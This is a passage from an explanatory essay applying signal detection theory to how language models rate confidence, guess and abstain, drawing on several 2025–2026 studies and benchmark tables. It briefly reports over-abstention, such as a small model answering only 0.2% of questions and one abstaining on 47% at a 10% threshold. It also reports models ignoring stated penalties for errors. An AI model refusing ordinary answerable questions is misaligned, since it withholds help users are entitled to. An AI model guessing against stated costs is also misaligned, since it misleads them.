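Higher temperatures raised AUC without adding to the models' knowledge. Cacioli attributes the increase to a wider spread of log probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones better. Errors caused by random sampling may also be easier to detect. At a low temperature, most errors are answers to which the model assigns a high probability. Raising the temperature adds errors in which the model happens to sample an unlikely token, and these have a low probability almost by definition.

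A rough calculation suggests that the extra wrong answers at high temperature could explain most of the rise in AUC. For every 100 questions, the Llama base model gave about 41 wrong answers at the lowest temperature and 66 at the highest. Suppose that the original 41 stayed as hard to detect, that the other 25 were slips with lower probabilities than every right answer, and that the evidence for right answers did not change. The AUC would then rise from 0.75 to 0.85, close to the measured 0.86. Real slips are unlikely to be so easy to detect, but high temperatures may also remove the right answers that the model was least sure of, which would raise the AUC further. Scoring one fixed set of answers at every temperature would separate these effects from the change in how scores become probabilities.

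Cacioli's later study of four models, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the result look less general. It reused the data from the first three models, added Gemma-2 and corrected many of the labels. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, every model's accuracy fell, but the information in its confidence changed materially only for the Llama base model. The original increase is least certain for Mistral. At T = 1, the first study gave this model an AUC of 0.71, while the later study's method gave 0.86 with the original labels and 0.79 with the corrected ones. The first two figures differ by about 0.14, as much as Mistral's whole temperature effect. The first study sorted log probabilities into bins of equal width, many of them nearly empty at low temperatures. Cacioli reported in that study that the AUC was robust to the choice of bins, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

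The first study also compared the two Llama models at T = 1 to see what changed with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned model's criterion was more liberal by 0.48, while sensitivity differed by only 0.06. This suggests that tuning mainly changed the overall level of confidence, but the comparison was exploratory and covered only one pair of models.

A prompt calling for caution barely changed the criterion in the two instruction-tuned models. It moved c by at most 0.11 and reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The prompt also made the models abstain on 10.6% and 8.0% of questions, which is a more cautious policy, but a c based on log probabilities may not reflect it.

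### Fluent errors and missed right answers

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its truth. Cacioli had each model score a reference answer to a question and the wrong answer it had given. In most conditions, the log probability barely separated the two, so sensitivity was about zero. When Cacioli replaced the model's own errors with randomly chosen wrong answers, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4.

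Cacioli concludes that the models have a real signal of truth and that the fluency of their own errors hides it. But the comparison with random answers probably makes that signal look stronger than it is. A random wrong answer may be the wrong kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a person, so a model can reject it without knowing the right answer. The comparison with a model's own errors is biased the other way, because the model produced those answers after finding them probable. An assistant has to judge its own answers, both right and wrong, and neither comparison quite measures how well it can do that.

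A multiple-choice test had the same problem. In theory, researchers should get similar estimates of an observer's sensitivity from its confidence and from its choices between alternatives. With four options, the instruction-tuned models chose correctly 97.5% and 94.5% of the time. Across models and subjects, the sensitivities from this test averaged 1.9 units higher than those from log probabilities. The wrong options were evidently much easier to reject than the models' own mistakes, and d' is hard to estimate accurately from scores so close to 100%.

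Scoring errors also affected the results. A check of 1,200 judgements found that the automatic scorer had marked 30.1% of the right answers wrong. Cacioli first argued that this only made the sensitivity estimates conservative, because the same questions would cause the same scoring errors at every temperature. The later study found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, which made comparisons between models unreliable. Mistral's AUC was also higher with the original labels than with the corrected ones, so the estimates were not always conservative. Of the answers that the corrected scorer rejects, 18.4% are in fact right, and this rate varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

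### The shape of the two curves

The theory applies only if answers with stronger evidence are more likely to be right. Cacioli found this pattern in all eight combinations of model and question set. Gemma-2's accuracy on TriviaQA, for example, rose from 31% in the quarter of answers with the lowest log probability to 54%, 69% and then 86% in the quarter with the highest.

The formulas for d' and c further assume two bell curves of equal width. A z-ROC plot, which shows z(H) against z(FA), tests this. Put the mean for wrong answers at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let right answers have mean m and standard deviation σ. At cut-off x, z(FA) = −x and z(H) = (m − x)/σ. Writing s for 1/σ gives

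z(H) = s·m + s·z(FA)

Bell curves therefore produce a straight line with slope s. The slope is 1 if the curves are equally wide, and less than 1 if the evidence for right answers varies more. In the temperature study, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, while memory experiments with people typically give about 0.8. Cacioli suggested that some right answers are very familiar to the model and others barely familiar, while wrong answers cluster in between.

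The later study again found straight lines, but the slopes were no longer consistent. On TriviaQA, they were 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Llama, 1.01 for Gemma-2 and 1.18 for the Llama base model. Correcting the labels was not the main reason for the change, since the new method gave slopes of 0.81, 0.86 and 1.18 for the three original models even with the old labels. The two curves therefore often differ in width, but which one is wider depends on the model, and the size of the difference depends on the estimation method.

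This affects d' directly. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) in the formula above gives

d' = s·m + (1 − s)x

so the cut-off no longer cancels out. With a slope of 0.57, raising the cut-off by one standard deviation increases the apparent d' by 0.43, although the evidence hasn't changed. With a slope of 1.18, it lowers d' by 0.18. A more cautious setting of the same model could thus look like an improvement or a decline in sensitivity. The index dₐ avoids this by using the slope:

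dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

It equals d' when s = 1. Estimating the slope requires several points on the curve, so a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough.

### How well can a model judge its own answers?

Deciding whether one's own answer is right is a second-order, or type-2, task. In an experiment, the first-order task might be to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the second-order task to rate one's confidence in that decision. An ideal observer uses the same evidence for both tasks, and is more confident the further the evidence is from the cut-off between positive and negative.

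For such an observer with no bias towards either response, type-2 AUC is about 0.66 at a d' of 1, 0.80 at 2 and 0.90 at 3. One model can therefore have a higher type-2 AUC than another only because it performs better on the first task.

Meta-d', which *Rescaling confidence* credits to a 2012 paper by Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, allows for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d' measures how efficiently the model uses its evidence when rating its confidence. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the decision. A model with a d' of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.5 has a ratio of 0.75, so its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.5.

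*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* applied signal detection theory to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

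| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | d' | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | meta-d'/d' | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | d' | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | meta-d'/d' | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Deleted "the" | d' | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | meta-d'/d' | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Every ratio was reliably below 1, so all three models lost some of the information in their evidence when they reported confidence. GPT-5 lost about 15% on each task, while Mistral had the best ratio on the first task but fell to 0.69 on the third. The type-2 AUC would have been misleading in some comparisons. For example, it was higher for DeepSeek judging positive and negative sentences than for Mistral judging speech and writing, even though Mistral had the better ratio. DeepSeek's AUC was higher only because its task was easier, with a d' of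 3.24 against 2.30.

The ratio is not perfectly independent of ability and bias either, as the same paper notes. It fits tasks with two possible responses, but an assistant answering an open question has no such pair. Researchers can relabel its answers as right and wrong, but Cacioli now argues that this makes the ratio meaningless, because d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence and correctness and the ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli reported these ratios in earlier versions of the study of four models but withdrew them in the July 2026 version.

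Cacioli instead measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. On TriviaQA, the reduction ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the Llama base model. This measure works for open questions, but it can't show how much better the model's confidence could have been, which the ratio was meant to show. It ranked the four models in the same order as the plain AUC did.

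The figures varied widely between subjects, even within a single model. They were lowest in science and technology for all four models. For Gemma-2, confidence removed 8% of the uncertainty in that subject and 28% in popular culture. A developer who relied on an average over subjects would trust the model's confidence too much on science questions.

### What happens when the base rate changes?

A more direct test of the theory is to tell a model how common the signal is, which should change the criterion but not sensitivity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test on six open base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, with AI texts as the signal. The evidence variable was the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. One sentence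 in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 combinations of model, training stage, set of texts and order of the answer options. The criterion, c, moved towards "AI" in 48 combinations. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under either prompt, so the criterion could not move. Across all 72, c changed by 1.19 on average, while d' changed by 0.14, rising in some combinations and falling in others. In the 14 combinations where neither prompt produced nearly uniform answers, c changed reliably in all 14 and d' in only three.

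This supports the theory better than the temperature study does, probably because the texts stayed the same, but the support is still approximate. The change in d' was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, and a change of 0.14 is not negligible when the sensitivities are small. The final models' sensitivities ranged from −1.01 to 0.68 with the basic prompt.

A negative d' means that human texts gave the model stronger evidence for "AI" than AI texts did. Bias can't cause this, because it shifts the evidence for every text equally. But the models' internal states did contain information that distinguished the two. Simple classifiers (probes) that Laubrock trained on these states reached a median d' of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper passages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The answers' d' was therefore low because of how the models used this information, and more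 knowledge would not necessarily have raised it.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these answers by 0.34 on average. But when the same models judged whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training corrected answers that several base models had got badly wrong. We therefore can't generalize from Cacioli's pair of Llama models, in which tuning appeared not to reduce sensitivity.

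The models' criterion moved in the right direction, but rarely by the right amount. For an ideal observer, raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of "AI" by 16, which raises the log odds by ln 16 = 2.77. Base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, much as people adjust too little to unequal base rates. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, far more than the ideal, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities in general. Wording also affected the size of the shift. Naming the share of human texts first reduced it from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* found that statements about risk also generally moved the criterion in the expected direction.

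### Using d' and c in practice

Language models best fit the theory's assumption that answers can be ranked by the strength of their evidence and divided by a cut-off. If a developer applies the cut-off outside the model, to scores for answers it has already produced, sensitivity also stays fixed, because moving the cut-off changes neither the answers nor the scores. Changing the temperature or the prompt may change sensitivity, so a developer who does either should measure the whole ROC curve again instead of assuming that the model has moved along the old one.

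The first assumption to drop is that the two distributions have equal width. The AUC does not need this assumption, and dₐ corrects for unequal widths, so either is safer than d' for comparing models whose criteria differ. If only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates is available, a difference in d' between a cautious model and one that answers readily may come partly from their criteria.

The labels need checking before any of these calculations, especially where a model was confident and the scorer marked its answer wrong. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct answers. They also dropped a question with a disputed answer. These changes raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. With so few real errors, a few wrong labels can change the AUC considerably.

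The wording of a confidence question also has to stay fixed. Meyer and colleagues reworded the question in two equivalent ways and kept the answers the same. The rewording moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a confidence cut-off of 0.8, and Sonnet's AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other.

The criterion can even depend on the order of the answer options. In Laubrock's experiment, the base version of OLMo 2 labelled 89% of the short chat messages as AI when the options came in one order and none when they came in the other. A value of c therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt, so a developer should measure it with the prompt the assistant will use.

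## Why do models guess, and do they stop when told what errors cost?

Most assistants have no external cut-off, so whether to answer depends on the model itself, which often guesses. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of guessing to how developers measure progress. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. With no penalty for errors, the best criterion is to answer everything.

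The paper examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields) and SWE-bench (software problems). Only WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests out of ten, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But its suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so a false answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

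Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that halves the number of false statements but slightly lowers accuracy will seem to make the model worse. A separate hallucination benchmark won't help much if developers give it less weight than the accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding a penalty for errors to existing benchmarks and stating it alongside each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes.

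Guessing begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, though benchmarks may explain why it persists. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to classify because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. The model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because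 the text repeats capitals many times. The result assumes that the model's probabilities match the overall statistics of the text, which is different from the calibration of stated confidence. Later training can break this match by teaching the model to abstain, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant.

### Two models with similar knowledge

Accuracy can hide a difference in criterion between models. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower at first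 because it withheld answers, some of which were right.

These figures give a rough estimate of GPT-5-mini's sensitivity and criterion, assuming that the 21.8% it got right when forced to answer include all the questions it got right when free to abstain. Its hit rate was then 16.0/21.8, or 0.73, and its false-alarm rate was 20.8/78.2, or 0.27, which gives a d' of about 1.25 and a c of about zero. Because the model could get so few questions right, that criterion is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.28 points. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would lose 4.8 points per 100 questions, and its best c would be about 1. It was much more cautious than o4-mini but still answered too readily for even a modest penalty.

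GPT-5-mini also complicates the incentive argument. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on 63% of these questions, which lowered its accuracy, so benchmark pressure alone can't be decisive. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they don't measure how much those scores influence developers.

### A check that cuts errors and lowers accuracy

Their main experiment tested whether a simple remedy for hallucination would improve benchmark scores. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results per 100 SimpleQA questions when the model isn't told how answers are scored. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty.

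| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check withheld more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it withheld 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so it raises the score if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. For the other three models, the break-even penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained least, perhaps because it had already abstained on a third of the questions without the check. Two thirds of its remaining errors passed the check, which can't catch a mistake the model repeats.

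Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring stated in the prompt. The check now improved the score of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty (L = 0), however, the prompt ruled out abstaining, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. That improvement shows that a second attempt can help a model guess. The evidence that abstaining helps when the attempts disagree comes from the higher penalties.

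Stating the penalty also helped the models when they ran without the check. At L = 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. The table gives their average scores without the check. The scores for the two highest penalties are as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
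|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Always abstaining scores zero, so every model would have done better at penalties of 3 and 9 by abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Pro averaged −1.50 at L = 9, so it must have answered at least 17% of all questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a total score can't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them reasonably and didn't apply the stated threshold.

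### Accuracy and hallucination rates in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from economically important fields, already penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and scores models from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the firm's listing from late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

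The firm also publishes an accuracy figure and a hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It equals πH, the base rate of correctness multiplied by the hit rate, so it depends on both the model's knowledge and how readily it answers.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. A model that gets 54% of questions right can't be wrong in 88% of its answers. The figures make sense if the rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

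hallucination rate = (1 − π)FA / (1 − πH)

This equals the false-alarm rate if the model withholds no right answers. Otherwise it is slightly lower, because the denominator also includes the right answers that the model withheld.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the late-2026 listing, at 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a definite answer. That gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but came first, with an index of 54, because it made fewer errors. It was not among the three most accurate entries, the third of which scored 66%, so its index implies at most about 12% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of no more than about 35%.

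A low hallucination rate can also come from a very strict criterion. In an earlier 2026 listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. This means it abstained on nearly every question it didn't get right. A model can achieve that by abstaining on nearly every question it is asked.

The penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58% on the same benchmark. It gave about 11 fewer right answers and 7 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore scores higher at a penalty of 1 point, but Opus 4.5 scores higher when the penalty is more than about 1.5 points.

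### Do higher penalties make models abstain more?

The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no such response in ten other models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their test, RiskEval, stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points per error and used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The models almost never abstained, even when one error would cancel 100 right answers.

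RiskEval also asked for a confidence rating with each answer, to check whether the models' decisions matched their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence and the threshold only 26% of the time. Telling the models in a second prompt to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

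The wording of RiskEval's prompt may have encouraged models to answer. It asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring. It also gave the points but not the confidence threshold, so the model had to work out that with a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it was at least 91% confident. The SimpleQA experiment stated the threshold directly.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that stating the threshold wasn't enough for smaller open models. It used the SimpleQA experiment's wording on 12 versions of models with three to eight billion parameters, at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% (penalties of 1, 3 and 9). It also tested the prompt with the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" added. The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

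| Prompt | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point with the line and lowered it by about five points without the line. With the line, abstention had little room to rise. But four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line also barely responded to the threshold.

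Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, a request to keep the reply to a few words cut abstention from 20% to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

### More abstention is not the same as the right threshold

A model that follows a stated threshold shouldn't abstain on a question when the threshold is 50% but answer it when the threshold is 90%, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 model versions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. Even when nobody knows the probability behind a decision, such reversals show that it didn't follow the threshold.

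The same study also tested whether models could apply a threshold when given the probability of being right. It showed a model its own earlier answer, stated that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At 70%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The study scored how much changing the threshold shifted decisions where it should, minus any shift where it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The average was 0.04, and it rose to only 0.18 when the prompt described a quiz without showing an actual question or answer.

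The models may have kept using their own judgement of the answer alongside the supplied probability. Versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave the two about equal weight. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability, so its weak response is better evidence of a failure to apply the threshold. Among larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on real questions by only about three points, so their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt didn't carry over to decisions about their own answers.

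A model can score well without following the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 averaged 0.33 points per question, well above the zero for always abstaining. But its usual level of caution happened to suit that penalty. Without the "I abstain" line, it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 36% at 75% and 37% at 90%.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the model's answers more selective by telling it how they would be scored, asking it to rate its confidence, and giving it five general principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p must exceed 70%. The model also had to guess after each abstention, so hit and false-alarm rates can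 be calculated, which ordinary abstention data don't allow.

The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of questions, many about obscure facts. The values of d' and c follow from the published rates, and the last column applies the 1, −1 and 0.4 payoff to all three prompts.

| Prompt | Coverage | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | −2.08 | −0.05 |
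| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.22 | −0.26 | 0.34 |

The prompts moved the criterion by up to 2.7 units, while the estimates of d' stayed between about 0.9 and 1.2. The lowest estimate is also the least certain because it comes from rates close to 1. The prompts seem to have changed mostly the criterion, and GPT-5 mini clearly can abstain in response to a prompt.

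With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini still didn't follow the payoff. Only 64.5% of its answers were right, so even their average accuracy was below the 70% threshold. It scored 0.34 points per question and would have scored 0.40 by always abstaining. It scored higher than with I-CALM when given the plain instruction to say "I don't know", which included no payoff. The best criterion for a d' of 1.22 would have been about 0.86, far stricter than the −0.26 that I-CALM produced. Zong and colleagues judge their method by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and how many right answers it keeps. Those are reasonable goals, but they differ from maximising the stated payoff.

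The plain instruction also had unpredictable effects. It reduced coverage to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which made Llama useless as an assistant.

Zong and colleagues tested the method's parts and found that the payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* adds that, in their results, changing this payoff mattered far more than changing the error penalty, and suggests that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the reward's size. An agent that maximised its expected score would respond to the size of both the reward and the penalty. At a penalty of 1, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.4 raises the threshold as much as keeping the reward at 0 and raising the penalty to about 2.3.

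Models can also abstain more often than the threshold warrants. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

A benchmark that tells models how they will be scored therefore needs to report more than a score or an abstention rate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

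### Applying the penalty outside the model

If a model doesn't follow the stated penalty, a developer can apply the threshold to its confidence instead. Wang and colleagues did this with the confidence ratings from RiskEval. This improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, divided by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

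On these questions, there is only weak evidence that the models had useful information about their uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that they did and failed to act on it. All ten models still scored below zero with the threshold applied, so always abstaining would have been better. Their stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 84 percentage points. Much of the improvement probably came from answering less often, which would help almost any model that gets most questions wrong.

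*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that applying an external cut-off to each model's recalibrated P(True) worked better than using the "I abstain" line. Cut-offs of 50%, 75% and 90% gave coverage of 46%, 17% and 4%, while coverage with the "I abstain" line stayed between 7% and 9% at all three thresholds. At the 50% threshold, the external cut-off scored 0.18 points per question and the "I abstain" line scored 0.05.

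The advantage was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds, and it depended on the questions used for calibration. When the study calibrated on TriviaQA and applied a 75% threshold to PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions and scored below zero. An external cut-off guarantees that coverage won't rise as the threshold rises, but the answers given may still be too inaccurate to be worth giving.

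### Choosing between two labels

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), the source of the meta-d' comparison in the previous section, found that models could adjust well to the cost of errors, whereas the results so far suggest that they respond poorly. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 sorted sentences into two categories under prompts that described a high risk in giving the first label, the second label or neither. The models could not abstain. A positive c here means that a model required more evidence before giving the second label.

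| Task | Risky label | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | First | −0.63 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| | Neither | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| | Second | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | First | −1.21 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| | Neither | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| | Second | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Deleted "the" | First | −1.43 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| | Neither | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
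| | Second | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved away from the risky label in every task, and its c was always more than 0.6 from zero in the expected direction. The other two models usually moved the same way, but much less. In the first task, GPT-5's c changed by 1.56 between the two risk prompts and DeepSeek's by 0.18. The best c is ln β/d', so with a d' of about 3.2, GPT-5's shift would suit a change in the cost ratio by a factor of about 150, and DeepSeek's a change by a factor of less than two.

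The prompts described the risk in words and gave no numerical costs, so the experiment shows the direction of each shift but not which was closer to ideal. In a few cases, the warning changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. In the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d' differed by about 40% between the prompt with a risky first label and the prompt with no stated risk.

### Why the results differ

Choosing between two labels may be easier than choosing to abstain. If one label becomes risky, the model can use the other and still complete the task, but if any wrong answer is risky, the only safe response is not to answer, which much of its training may have discouraged. Abstaining also requires the model to judge whether its own answer is right, whereas labelling requires it to judge the sentence. The first explanation fits the finding that the "I abstain" line, a short reminder that abstaining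 is a valid reply, had a larger effect than any change in the threshold.

The studies also tested different abilities. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, a model succeeds if it moves c in the right direction. To follow a threshold of 75%, it must set c at a particular value, then move it by the right amount when the threshold becomes 90%. GPT-5 moved c in the right direction in the labelling tasks. In the SimpleQA experiment it also abstained more as penalties rose, but it scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. Both findings are consistent with GPT-5 adjusting c in the right direction but not accurately.

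Differences between models explain some of the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2, which barely abstained in RiskEval, is closely related to the DeepSeek model whose criterion moved only slightly in the labelling tasks. GPT-5 responded more strongly in both experiments that included it. But GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no scoring stated, on 44% of PopQA questions with I-CALM and on almost none in RiskEval, so the questions and the wording of the prompt must matter too.

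An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the names of the responses. A model would see a series of statements, half of them true, and choose one of two responses to each. One response would earn 1 point if the statement was true and lose L points if it was false, and the other would always earn nothing. One version of the prompt would call the responses "true" and "false", another "assert" and "abstain", and a third would use two neutral letters. The best criterion is the same in all three versions. Testing each version with L set to 1, 3 and 9 would show whether the model's criterion, c, moves as the penalty rises and whether it moves as far as it should. For a model with a d' of 1.5, the best c rises by (ln 9)/1.5, or about 1.46, between the lowest and highest penalties.

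If the model is reluctant to abstain, c should rise with the penalty when the second response is "false" but barely change when it is "abstain". If the model has trouble placing the threshold, c should change by the wrong amount in every version. Supplying the probability that each statement is true would then show whether the model estimates probabilities badly or misapplies the rule to its estimates. The researchers could repeat the test using the model's own answers as the statements, recorded beforehand so that changing the penalty couldn't alter them. If c changes for other people's statements but not for the model's own answers, the model has trouble judging its own work. The test should include GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and several of the small open models, since the existing studies mostly tested different models with different prompts.

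## Can caution be changed without changing what a model can tell apart?

Moving the criterion can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. The cautious assistant in the first example, with d' = 1.5 and c = 0.5, withholds 40% of its right answers and gives 11% of its wrong ones. Lowering c to 0 would make it withhold only 23% of its right answers but give 23% of its wrong ones. Raising d' to 2.5 while keeping c at 0.5 would also reduce the right answers withheld to 23%, but the assistant would give only 4% of its wrong ones. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 0.77 with the lower c and to 0.87 with the higher d'.

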